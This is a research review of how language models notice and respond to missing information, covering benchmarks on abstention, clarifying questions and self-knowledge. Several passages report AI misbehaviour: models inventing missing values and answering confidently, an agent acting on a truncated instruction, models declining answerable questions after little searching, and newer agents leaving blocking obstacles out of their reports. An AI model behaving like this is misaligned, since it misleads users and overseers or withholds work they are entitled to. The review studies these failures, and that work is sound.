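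The two Qwen3.5 models give the cleanest comparison of sizes. With reasoning, the 27B model made 12 errors and the 9B model made 20, a gap that could be due to chance on 120 pairs. Each pair also had eight altered versions. Over all nine versions, the larger model's error rate was about four points lower, both with reasoning (16% against 20%) and without it (39% against 43%). Reasoning had a much larger effect on this test than the threefold difference in size, lowering both models' error rates by about 23 points.

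Among the other models, larger ones didn't consistently do better. Opus 4.5 did slightly worse than Qwen3.5-27B, though it is probably far larger than 27 billion parameters (Anthropic doesn't publish its size). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the largest of the three Qwen models and made the most errors. But it uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, and the Qwen models that use more parameters at a time made fewer errors. With three models from two releases, that may be a coincidence. GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin, but OpenAI doesn't publish its size, and its training may explain the result as well as its size. Longer reasoning doesn't explain its lead, since the Qwen models wrote more reasoning than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.5 and improved less than GPT-5.5.

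The prompt also names the scoring system without listing its rules. A model could understand what makes a record decidable and still choose wrongly because it misremembers how many points a blood test adds to a pancreatitis score. Smaller models generally recall fewer facts, so some of the gap between the 9B and 27B models may come from memory. Including the rules in the prompt would separate errors of memory from errors of judgment, but the team didn't test that.

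### Counting facts instead of checking them

Suppose Patient B's record also lists the patient's age as 68. Being under 75 adds no points, so the total is 1 without an earlier stroke and 3 with one. The verdict is still undetermined, but the record now covers four of the five items, while Patient A's covers three.

Additions like this made the models more likely to choose the wrong patient. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning got 10% of the original pairs wrong. Its error rate rose to 24% when the team added a relevant fact to the undecidable record, but fell to 5% when they added the fact to the decidable record instead. Watanabe and colleagues call this *factor coverage bias*, the tendency to treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that it is sufficient.

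The extra length of the record can't be the cause, because irrelevant text had the opposite effect. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a mother's osteoarthritis, made models without reasoning less likely to choose that patient. Longer additions had a larger effect. When irrelevant text made the decidable record four times as long, Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning chose the wrong patient 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With reasoning, its error rate was about 20% whichever record contained the added text.

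Reasoning was much less effective at reducing the pull of relevant facts, measured as the error rate when the fact is in the undecidable record minus the error rate when it is in the decidable one. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had the largest pull of the five models, at 29 points. With the most reasoning its pull fell to 3 points, but it made too few errors to tell whether any bias remained. In the other four models the pull was still 13 to 19 points with reasoning, and in three of them it was larger than without reasoning. Greater size did not reduce the pull either, which with reasoning was 19 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 13 in Qwen3.5-9B.

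The bias may be partly a sensible response to uncertainty. In ordinary records, more known facts make it more likely that the verdict is settled, so a model that can't recall the exact rules has some reason to prefer the fuller record. But the bias would still cause errors in use, such as giving a verdict on a long record that lacks the decisive fact, or asking for an invasive test when two facts already settle the matter.

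It also casts doubt on other tests of sufficiency. An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers made its undecidable cases by deleting facts from complete ones, so a model that only counted facts would have scored well. The same is true of any test that makes insufficient prompts only by deletion.

### Noticing a gap and measuring it

A model that notices that information is missing may still misjudge how much. Huang and colleagues tested both abilities in August 2026 with MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in maths, logic, gene regulation, medicine and the game Twenty Questions. In the logic problems, a model gets a list of rules about an imaginary person called Alice, such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then she is stubborn", some facts about her, and a question about one more trait.

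Of the 600 logic problems, 200 lack one fact, 200 lack two and 200 lack three. The model could reply that the question was already answerable, give the smallest number of further facts needed, from one to four, or say that something was missing but it wasn't sure how much. On average, models called only 0.6% of the problems answerable.

These high scores can't show whether the models distinguish incomplete problems from complete ones, because the set contains no complete problems. A program that always printed "something is missing" would have scored 100%, and the models may likewise call every such puzzle incomplete.

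The number of missing facts does vary, so the models' estimates of it are more informative. Most estimates were too low. When two facts were missing, models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. GPT-5 gave the right number for 94% of problems that lacked one fact, 50% of those that lacked two and 26% of those that lacked three. Part of this drop may come from a tendency to give low numbers, since a model that always answered "one" would get every problem in the first group right and all the others wrong.

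Averaging the scores for the three groups removes the advantage of any such habit, because a model that always gives the same reply then scores at most 33%. By this measure, the open-weight Qwen3.5 models improved with size, from 42% at 4 billion parameters to about 45% at 9 and 27 billion and 52% at 122 billion. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models did not improve with size at their high reasoning setting, scoring 54% at 20 billion parameters and 50% at 120 billion. GPT-5 scored 56% and GPT-5-mini 50%.

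### Naming the missing fact

To ask a useful question, a model has to know which fact is missing. QuestBench, a 2025 benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests the simplest case, in which one more fact is enough to solve the problem. The model chooses a question from a list, which has 38 options on average for the logic problems. Any question whose answer would settle the problem counts as correct.

OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model tested on logic, chose correctly 50% of the time. A conventional search program that looked five steps back from the question got 81%. o1-preview scored 98% on school maths problems written as equations, which are much shorter, so its weakness on logic was not a general inability to spot missing facts. Accuracy on logic fell as problems had more variables and needed longer chains of deduction.

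Li and colleagues also tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first with instructions alone and then with four solved examples in the prompt.

| Problems | Examples in prompt | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | None | 0.1 | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| Logic | Four | 25.1 | 21.6 | 26.3 |
| Maths as equations | None | 32.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| Maths as equations | Four | 90.7 | 86.8 | 96.7 |
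| Maths in words | None | 49.7 | 41.0 | 71.2 |
| Maths in words | Four | 37.5 | 55.6 | 66.7 |

The smallest model's score in the first row is so far below chance that it suggests a problem with how the model replied, rather than the lack of an ability that appears somewhere between 2 and 9 billion parameters. It got only one of 1,150 logic problems right, while random choices would have been right roughly one time in seven. With four examples, it scored almost as well as the 27B model. Examples also removed most of the gap on equations, but the 27B model stayed well ahead on maths word problems.

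A model might choose the wrong question because it couldn't have solved the problem even with the missing information. To check, Li and colleagues counted only logic problems that a model could solve after they restored a missing fact, and accuracy at choosing the question barely changed. But this filter was weak because the problems had yes/no answers and a model had to solve only one of possibly several completed versions. Guessing would often have been enough, and even the 2B model passed the filter on 1,101 of the 1,150 problems.

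Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence on the same kind of puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B answered at least 98% of the problems correctly when given all the missing facts. But when it was told that exactly one fact was missing and asked to name it, it was right only 43% of the time. The 27B and 122B versions scored 47% and 44%, so a model more than ten times as large did about as well. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 78%, so the task is feasible for current models.

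Accuracy dropped quickly as the number of missing facts increased. When the prompt didn't give the number of missing facts, Gemini 3 Flash reached 70% accuracy with one fact missing. With two missing, no model identified exactly which facts were missing more than 40% of the time, and with three, none did so more than 20% of the time.

These figures probably understate how useful the models' questions would be in conversation. Almost every logic problem could be settled by any of several equally small sets of facts, about nine on average when two facts are missing. The team picked one set and told the models not to ask for the alternatives. When three facts were missing, the chosen set also tended to require longer deductions than the alternatives, so the rule often left the models with the harder option.

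The exact-match score also counts a list with one unnecessary fact as a failure. When one fact was missing and the prompt didn't say so, the 122B model's list included that fact 63% of the time, but listed it alone only 24% of the time. For the 9B model, the figures were 52% and 25%. The larger model's advantage disappeared when each model could name just one fact, so it found the right fact more often only by naming more facts.

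### Knowing when to stop asking

In the interactive part of MT-InfoSeek, a model asks for one fact at a time and answers when it judges that it has enough. A program gives truthful replies, chosen to leave as many outcomes open as possible. Every problem starts incomplete and becomes complete once the model has asked the right questions, so the test can catch both models that answer too soon and models that keep asking when they already have enough.

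The table shows when models stopped on problems that lacked three facts. In the gene problems, a model gets the rules by which genes switch one another on and off, and must work out which stable pattern the network will reach. It can ask whether particular genes are on at the start. The figures are percentages of attempts, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Logic: too early | Logic: on time | Logic: too late | Genes: too early | Genes: on time | Genes: too late |
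|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25 | 9 | 66 | 68 | 10 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29 | 6 | 66 | 64 | 15 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24 | 9 | 67 | 57 | 9 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60 | 14 | 27 | 76 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14 | 7 | 79 | 43 | 37 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 14 | 82 | 20 | 72 | 8 |

On the logic problems, GPT-5 almost always gathered enough facts but usually kept asking after it had them, while Gemini 3 Flash tended to stop too early. Both models stopped at the right moment 14% of the time, so on logic they differ mostly in caution. On the gene problems, GPT-5 was clearly a better judge than GPT-5-mini or any of the Qwen models, with fewer errors of both kinds.

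Among the Qwen3.5 models, size made no difference on the logic problems. On the gene problems, the larger models were less likely to answer too early, but the 122B model more often kept asking questions after it had enough information, so it stopped on time no more often than the 9B model.

Models can judge very precisely whether they have enough information when a problem shows how its facts depend on each other. On a set of complicated arithmetic problems written as equations, GPT-5-mini gathered every fact it needed and asked too many questions in at most 0.4% of cases. Arithmetic is probably easier because every missing quantity is needed regardless of the values of the others, so a model can list them all at the start. In the logic and gene problems, one reply may determine the answer or make another fact relevant, so the model has to check again after each reply.

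More reasoning again had a larger effect than more parameters. On logic problems with three missing facts, gpt-oss-20B gathered enough information in 51% of attempts at its medium reasoning setting and 82% at its high one. The 120B version reached 69% and 90%, so the smaller model at high reasoning did better than the larger one at medium. But most of the improvement was in attempts where the model kept asking questions after it had enough information, and neither version stopped on time in more than 9% of attempts.

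Some models stopped early even though they could have found the missing information. Huang and colleagues reran the logic problems with three missing facts and rejected any answer given before the third question, without telling the models which questions to ask. The share of attempts that gathered enough information rose from 28% to 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 56% to 66% for Qwen3-4B. The share barely changed for gpt-oss-20B and GPT-5-mini, which had stopped early much less often.

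The standard prompt included a sentence saying that the initial facts were insufficient, which was a large hint. When the team removed that sentence from the logic prompt, Qwen3-4B gathered enough information 14 percentage points less often, while the other three models showed no change beyond what chance could explain. On the gene problems, the drop was 14 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8 for Qwen3-4B and 5 for gpt-oss-20B, with no clear change for GPT-5-mini. The weaker models had relied partly on the hint to recognize that information was missing.

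## Does noticing that information is missing stop a model from answering?

Models often notice that information is missing but answer anyway. Reasoning models in particular may write in their working that a number is missing, make one up, and finish with a definite answer. People who leave a fact out of a question usually don't realise it, so they don't ask the model whether the question is complete. The model has to notice the gap and point it out without being asked.

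### Twenty sets of questions

The broadest test of this behaviour is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025. They tested 20 models on its 20 datasets, which contain answerable questions as well as more than 35,000 unanswerable ones of six kinds.

| Kind | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | The supplied facts omit one that the answer needs | A dose per kilogram, with no weight |
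| Underspecified intent | The question doesn't show what the user means | "Who is the prime minister?", with no country |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Which of two cities is nicer |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Who holds a sporting record today |
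| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Whether other planets have life |

Most of the datasets already existed. The team made three more from standard maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question, so a word problem might become just "How many apples are left?"

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. Models seldom declined answerable questions, so the researchers paid less attention to that error. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Average recall was almost the same in Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

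Scoring errors can't explain that flat result, because they would shrink a strong effect of model size but not hide it. If the judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, consistent with its 88% agreement with human labels, a real 10-point gap between two models would appear as 7.6 points.

However, an average over 20 datasets can hide opposite trends. On the shortened school maths problems, models that solved more of the complete versions also abstained more. On questions about recent events, more accurate models abstained less, perhaps because a model that remembers more is more likely to have an outdated answer.

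Maths problems also gave a different result for model size in a later test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave unanswerable problems to five reasoning models in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. Three were R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the written reasoning of its large R1 model. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable problems that the four Qwen-based models declined. The word problems come from a set that AbstentionBench also uses.

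| Model | Altered competition problems | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21 | 48 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47 | 80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54 | 82 |

The larger model abstained more often in all four comparisons, but the percentages imply that each set had only about 300 problems, so only the 16-point gap between the two R1-Distill models is clearly too large to be chance. The difference between families was larger, with Qwen3-8B declining to answer the word problems at a rate 30 percentage points higher than R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, despite having little more than half the parameters.

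Liu and colleagues told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The main AbstentionBench runs included no such instruction. Larger models may be better at noticing missing information but abstain more often only when the prompt or the training makes "I don't know" an acceptable reply. Neither team tested this by varying model size and instructions together.

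### When a passage lacks the answer

Information can also be missing when a search returns text that doesn't answer the question. Joren and colleagues studied this in 2024 with three sets of questions. They used their automatic rater to separate passages with enough information to answer the question from those without it, and classified each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention.

The larger models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) mostly answered well when the passages were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they were insufficient. Claude abstained more than the other two on insufficient passages, but also gave fewer correct answers. Smaller models, such as Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, often answered wrongly or abstained even when the passages were sufficient. Larger models were therefore better at using the information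 they had, but much less consistently better at abstaining when information was missing.

Adding passages made all three large models abstain less. Gemini's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%, Claude's from 84% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that even unhelpful text makes models more likely to answer.

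Judging whether a model should have abstained is harder here than with the dog's missing weight, because the models often answered correctly from insufficient passages. Sometimes a model had learned the whole answer in training, but Joren and colleagues also found cases in which the passage supplied one part and the model had learned the rest in training. For example, a passage might list the actresses in a film when the question is which role one of them played in a television series.

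Models also got some answers right by luck, since a guess will be right half the time on a yes/no question or a question about which of two bands has more members. Some questions were ambiguous and the model picked the intended meaning, and in a few cases the rater had mislabelled the passage.

These cases make any single score misleading. Suppose a model gets 100 questions with insufficient passages, answers 50 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 20. Counting every answer as a failure gives 80 failures, even though 50 of those answers were correct. Counting only wrong answers gives 30 failures, but credits the model for lucky guesses. The first method suits a system that must base every answer on its documents, such as a legal search tool, while the second suits a general assistant if the questions are hard to guess.

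Withholding every answer when the passage is insufficient would discard many correct ones. Joren and colleagues instead predicted which answers were wrong by combining the answering model's confidence with a separate small model's label for whether the passage was sufficient. A program then withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. When it withheld most answers, adding the label raised the accuracy of Gemma's remaining answers on one dataset by more than 10% compared with using confidence alone. On another dataset, the label didn't help with Gemma because the model was wrong so often.

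### What reasoning training changes

Kirichenko and colleagues thought models trained to reason at length might be better at spotting unanswerable questions. To check, they compared two reasoning models with their closest instruction-tuned counterparts: DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even on maths and science, the focus of their training, although s1.1 correctly answered more of the problems with no information missing than Qwen2.5 did.

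Longer reasoning didn't reliably increase abstention. The team cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and then made it answer. With more reasoning, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed level on one set of maths problems and fell on another. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend. Adjusting the reasoning setting on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

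The team also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first two stages, instruction tuning and training on preferences between responses, raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. The exception was questions with missing facts, where abstention dropped sharply during instruction tuning. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, lowered abstention overall. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the instruction examples included few incomplete problems and that the final rewards favoured definite answers.

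Two pairs of models and one training series are weak evidence for a general rule, but a later comparison covered more families. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models of 4 billion to 32 billion parameters with instruction-tuned versions. They used questions from AbstentionBench and school maths problems from QuestBench that lack one number. The instruction-tuned models did better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others, a result that came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning models showed the opposite pattern.

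Reasoning training also improves answers to complete questions, which could explain part of that reversal. But the prompt warned the reasoning models that information might be missing and told them to stop and decline as soon as they found a gap. Reasoning training therefore appears to weaken abstention even when the user asks for it.

### How early the doubt appears

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people were better at abstaining on such questions than every reasoning model tested, at least when asked directly whether a question was answerable. They recruited 126 people and kept the results of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person read six maths or common-sense questions, labelled each one "answerable" or "not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing. The participants recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less reliably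 than answerable ones.

The comparison somewhat favours the people. They first saw an example of each kind, with the correct choice and sample answers shown. They could also abstain by pressing a button, while the models wrote free replies that another model classified. The people worked from a set of 24 questions that the researchers had selected for sounding natural. The human results are a useful reference point, but they don't measure how often people notice missing information in ordinary conversation.

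People took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the reasoning models tended to write more when information was missing. The four small models that the team later trained averaged 1,261 tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones.

Most of that extra text came after the model had mentioned that information was missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues split the working into sentences and had another model mark those that mentioned missing information. On unanswerable questions, the first such sentence came within roughly the first quarter of the working. The models then kept going, often by estimating the missing value. For example, if a problem didn't give the number of students on a campus, a model might propose a typical number and calculate with it.

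When a model first mentions that information is missing, though, it may not have concluded that the problem can't be solved. The marking rules counted any sentence that described a value as unknown or not given, even if the model then suggested a way round it. "The price isn't given, so we have to work it out" would count, although it is a good step in a problem that has a solution. Some of the later working may therefore be a sensible check on whether the missing value can be derived, but estimating a number that nothing in the problem determines is not such a check.

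Liu and colleagues identified two kinds of failure. In some cases, the model invented the missing detail and used it to answer, for example by calculating a saving from a handling charge the question never mentioned. In others, it reasoned in circles until it reached a limit of 10,000 tokens. To find out what the models had concluded, the researchers interrupted their reasoning at natural breaks and asked for an immediate answer. The models said "I don't know" on more than half of the questions where they had run out of tokens. They also did so on a smaller but notable share of the questions where they had invented a detail, and that share rose with model size.

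The title of their paper calls this erring "knowingly", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A model with many stopping points may say "I don't know" at one of them by luck. When the researchers asked for reasons, the models usually identified the right flaw, but the request told them that the question was unanswerable. In the failed cases, the models also said "I don't know" at fewer stopping points than in successful ones, and gave it a lower probability. Many of these models seem to have wavered over whether the question was answerable, rather than deciding that it wasn't and answering anyway.

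Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether models that notice missing information then abstain, in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They used four of the AbstentionBench datasets, including the medical one on which models had done badly, and maths problems with a premise removed. A judge model read the working to check whether the tested model had recognised that something was missing, and the final reply to check whether it had abstained.

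R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed that information was missing in 45% of the incomplete questions but abstained on only 19%. A newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, noticed the gap in 53% and abstained on 21%. Five human readers checked 200 of the abstentions and found that the model had identified the missing information in all of them. The models therefore abstained only when they noticed a gap, and they did so in only about 40% of those cases. They need to improve at noticing gaps as well as at abstaining, since they missed the gap in about half of the questions.

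### Why reasoning helps in one test and hurts in another

These results seem to conflict with the medical test by Watanabe and colleagues, in which reasoning cut GPT-5.5's error rate from 34% to 2%. They switched reasoning on and off in the same models, whereas the 24% drop in abstention comes from comparing different models. Newer and stronger models might also be better at both steps. But longer reasoning within a single model, s1.1, didn't improve abstention, so the type of comparison can't fully explain the conflict.

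More importantly, the prompts ask for different things. Watanabe and colleagues asked which of two records was sufficient, so the answer was itself a judgment about sufficiency, and better reasoning led directly to a better answer. When the question is how many milligrams to give a dog, that judgment is only an intermediate step. To act on it, the model has to stop looking for a number and give a different kind of reply. Training that rewards only definite answers gives the model no practice at this.

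If this explanation is right, asking the same model to check for missing information before solving the problem should mostly change what it does after noticing a gap. Gu and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to check that it had everything it needed, say so if something was missing, and otherwise answer in as few tokens as possible. The figures are percentages of incomplete questions, except in the last column.

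| Model | Prompt | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstained, out of cases noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Ordinary | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Check first | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Ordinary | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Check first | 72.8 | 65.8 | 90.4 |

The new prompt helped the models notice missing information, but it mainly made them more likely to abstain once they had noticed it. The two effects can be separated because the abstention rate is the share of gaps the model noticed times the share of those on which it abstained. If the prompt had changed only noticing, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B would have abstained on 23% of the questions and the Qwen3 model on 29%. If it had changed only how often they abstained after noticing, the rates would have been 42% and 48%.

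The request for brevity may have contributed. The models' working on incomplete questions shrank to about a third of its length, which left less room for inventing values. Brevity also lowered accuracy on complete questions, from 92% to 89% in one model and from 98% to 94% in the other. Both models still answered about 99% of those questions, so declining to answer explains only a small part of the drop.

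Instructions can also help models act on what they have noticed. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, describing situations in which the model shouldn't answer directly. With this prompt, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often, and they rarely declined answerable questions as a result. The team still doubts that an instruction can give a model the ability to reason about uncertainty.

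Liu and colleagues used a probe to detect signs in a model's activations that a question was unanswerable, then interrupted the model's reasoning and encouraged it to abstain. The abstention rate on the altered competition problems rose from 17% to 61% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54% to 78% in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on the answerable versions fell by at most 2.5 points across all five models.

That method gave no benefit when Tsvilodub and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Thinking with their own prompt, which already asked for early abstention. Abstention stayed at 79%, and the model wrongly declined a third of the answerable questions. The prompt and the interruption may correct the same weakness. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning model can therefore abstain fairly often when clearly instructed to, at least on questions like these.

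### What newer models do

In tests from late 2025 and 2026, models abstained anywhere from under 20% to over 80% of the time. They may still answer when given an explicit option to abstain. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models clinical multiple-choice questions that lacked necessary facts and included "insufficient information" among the options. GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time, the smaller GPT-4o-mini 37%, and the newer GPT-5 only 19%.

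Recent models did much better when the missing information was more obvious. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested models on 50 medical conversations with half of the user's last message removed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave an inappropriately confident reply in 6% of them, GPT-5.5 in 14%, Grok 4.3 in 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%. With so few conversations, only the difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash is clear. GPT-5.5 judged all the replies, including its own, so its place in the ranking is unreliable.

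*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested a subtler omission by removing the words that identified what a question was about. Five models asked for clarification or declined in only 34% of cases, and each model's rate was between 32% and 36%. The omission also made answers less accurate. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, it was right on only the complete version 97 times and on only the incomplete version 20 times.

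In *EarthRecord* (2026), a November test of models that use software tools to study satellite images, the opposite error was also common. Every question allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer, and it was correct for 12 of them. Each model tried those 12 questions three times. Ten models answered correctly in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, but Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5.

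Some of the models that did well on those questions also declined many that they could have answered. On 41 questions that required a map, GPT-6 Astra declined to answer in 59% of attempts and GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's lighter model, in 8%. When they answered, Astra was right 98% of the time and Sol 78%. But because Astra answered so few, it was right in only 41% of all attempts, compared with 72% for Sol.

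This caution may come from too little searching rather than good judgement. On the wider set of questions about recognising features in images, Astra and two GPT-6.1 models usually declined after two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image, but typically made five to ten calls when they answered. Astra declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Enough evidence was therefore available for at least those 12, and "insufficient evidence" was true only of what Astra had looked at.

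Training again seems to matter at least as much as size. GPT-6.1 Sol declined to answer in 46% of its attempts at the map questions, compared with 8% for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, but size alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change from one update.

When a model acts on a user's behalf, failing to notice missing information can lead it to take a wrong action. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which an instruction broke off mid-sentence and Gemini 3 Flash still forwarded an email and saved a medical record without asking what was missing. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake. It had the order number it needed but asked for the customer's account number before going ahead.

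Whether a model stops also depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks with the goal, the background or the rules removed. When the goal was missing, which left the agents with nothing to do, 80% of attempts neither completed the task nor broke a rule. When the rules were missing, the agents nearly always carried on, since a task can look complete to an agent that has never seen its rules. In one task, creating a storage bucket, 49 of 60 attempts finished but broke the missing rules, and none succeeded.

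An agent may also discover partway through a task that something it needs is missing and not mention this in its report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

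## Do larger models know better what they themselves know?

A complete question can still be too hard for a model or require a fact the model never learned. To recognize this, the model has to assess its own knowledge and ability as well as the text. Early studies found that larger models did this better, but most of those studies read probabilities from base models or trained the models to make the judgement. When researchers directly ask recent chat models whether they will succeed at a task, the larger and newer models succeed more often but aren't consistently better at predicting which tasks they will succeed at.

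### Judging an answer after writing it

The best-known evidence for an effect of size comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models shared a design and training set-up, so differences between them are much easier to attribute to size than differences between models from several companies.

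The team's first measure, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being right. The model first answers a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" The researchers then put the question and the answer into a new prompt, which asks whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false. They measure P(True) as the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as its reply, rather than asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

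Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for most answers and matched accuracy poorly. Adding twenty examples improved calibration much more than discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. If a model has named Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once as the third president, for example, those answers are some evidence against Monroe. Showing the model its own answers helped more with short answers than with maths solutions or computer code.

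Larger models did better on almost every task. Kadavath and colleagues compared the accuracy of all a model's answers with the accuracy of just those it rated more likely true than false. Accuracy was higher for the answers the model rated likely true, and the gap widened with model size.

This result is stronger than it looks, because each model judged its own answers, and larger models' answers are harder to judge. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a small model had written them, probably because small models make cruder mistakes. The 52-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller models even though it had to catch its own subtler mistakes.

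The models' accuracy and calibration both fell sharply when the team replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, including when it was given 20 examples. Three years later, GPT-5 tended not to choose "insufficient information" in clinical questions, which looks like a similar problem.

### Predicting success from the question alone

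P(True) requires an answer to judge. The team's second measure, P(IK), short for "I know", predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly before it tries. The team had a model answer each of a large set of trivia questions 30 times. A question it got right 20 times went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The team added a small component that outputs one number at the end of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model to predict these labels.

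Under these labels, a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three-quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picks a number at random will usually appear to know the answer.

P(IK) comes from a component added to the model rather than from the model's text, so it is closer to a probe than to a report. The team also tried training models to write their confidence as a percentage, hoping this would work better on new kinds of task, but put the approach aside after early trials showed no major gains. The P(IK) results therefore show what training can extract from a model, not what the model would say if a user asked.

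On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the largest model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. It was also well calibrated, but calibration was worse in the smallest models. The table shows how two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model did on other tasks, one trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks in the table.

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia | AUROC after training on four tasks |
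|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths in words (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Trivia training carried over well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other three tasks. Calibration worsened more than discrimination did. On the missing-word task, the trivia-trained model predicted a low chance of success on nearly every passage, including many it could complete. Its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% every time.

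Larger models generally transferred better from trivia training to the arithmetic, missing-word and Python tasks, as measured by AUROC. But each model's labels came from its own successes, which could account for some of the trend.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt, so it bears on whether models can tell when they have sufficient context. The largest model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. This rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The article's first sentence gives the founding date. The model's P(IK) training used only questions without articles, so it had not taught the model that an article could make a question answerable.

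Relevant articles also raised P(IK) on average across many trivia questions, and shorter articles raised it more than longer ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest this is because the answer is easier to find in a short article. Some of the rise may come from the mere presence of relevant text, so an article on the right subject that lacks the answer would have been a more demanding test.

A second experiment comes closer to that test. The team added hints to school maths problems and measured how P(IK) changed. Hints that led to the right answer raised it, and longer portions of a good hint generally raised it more. Hints written for a different problem lowered it, so P(IK) reflects more than the amount of text. Hints with faulty working on the right problem produced lower values than good hints, but still inflated P(IK) to some extent.

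### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model can predict many of its failures without knowing anything about itself. Most models fail at obscure trivia and long proofs, so a model that recognises hard questions will often correctly predict whether it can answer. Larger models might do better at self-assessment only because they are better at judging how hard a question is.

To separate the two explanations, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models of the same design on different texts. Model A answered 650 trivia questions that Model B got wrong, and Model B answered 826 that Model A got wrong. Because only one model got each of these questions right, a question's general difficulty is little help in predicting which model will succeed.

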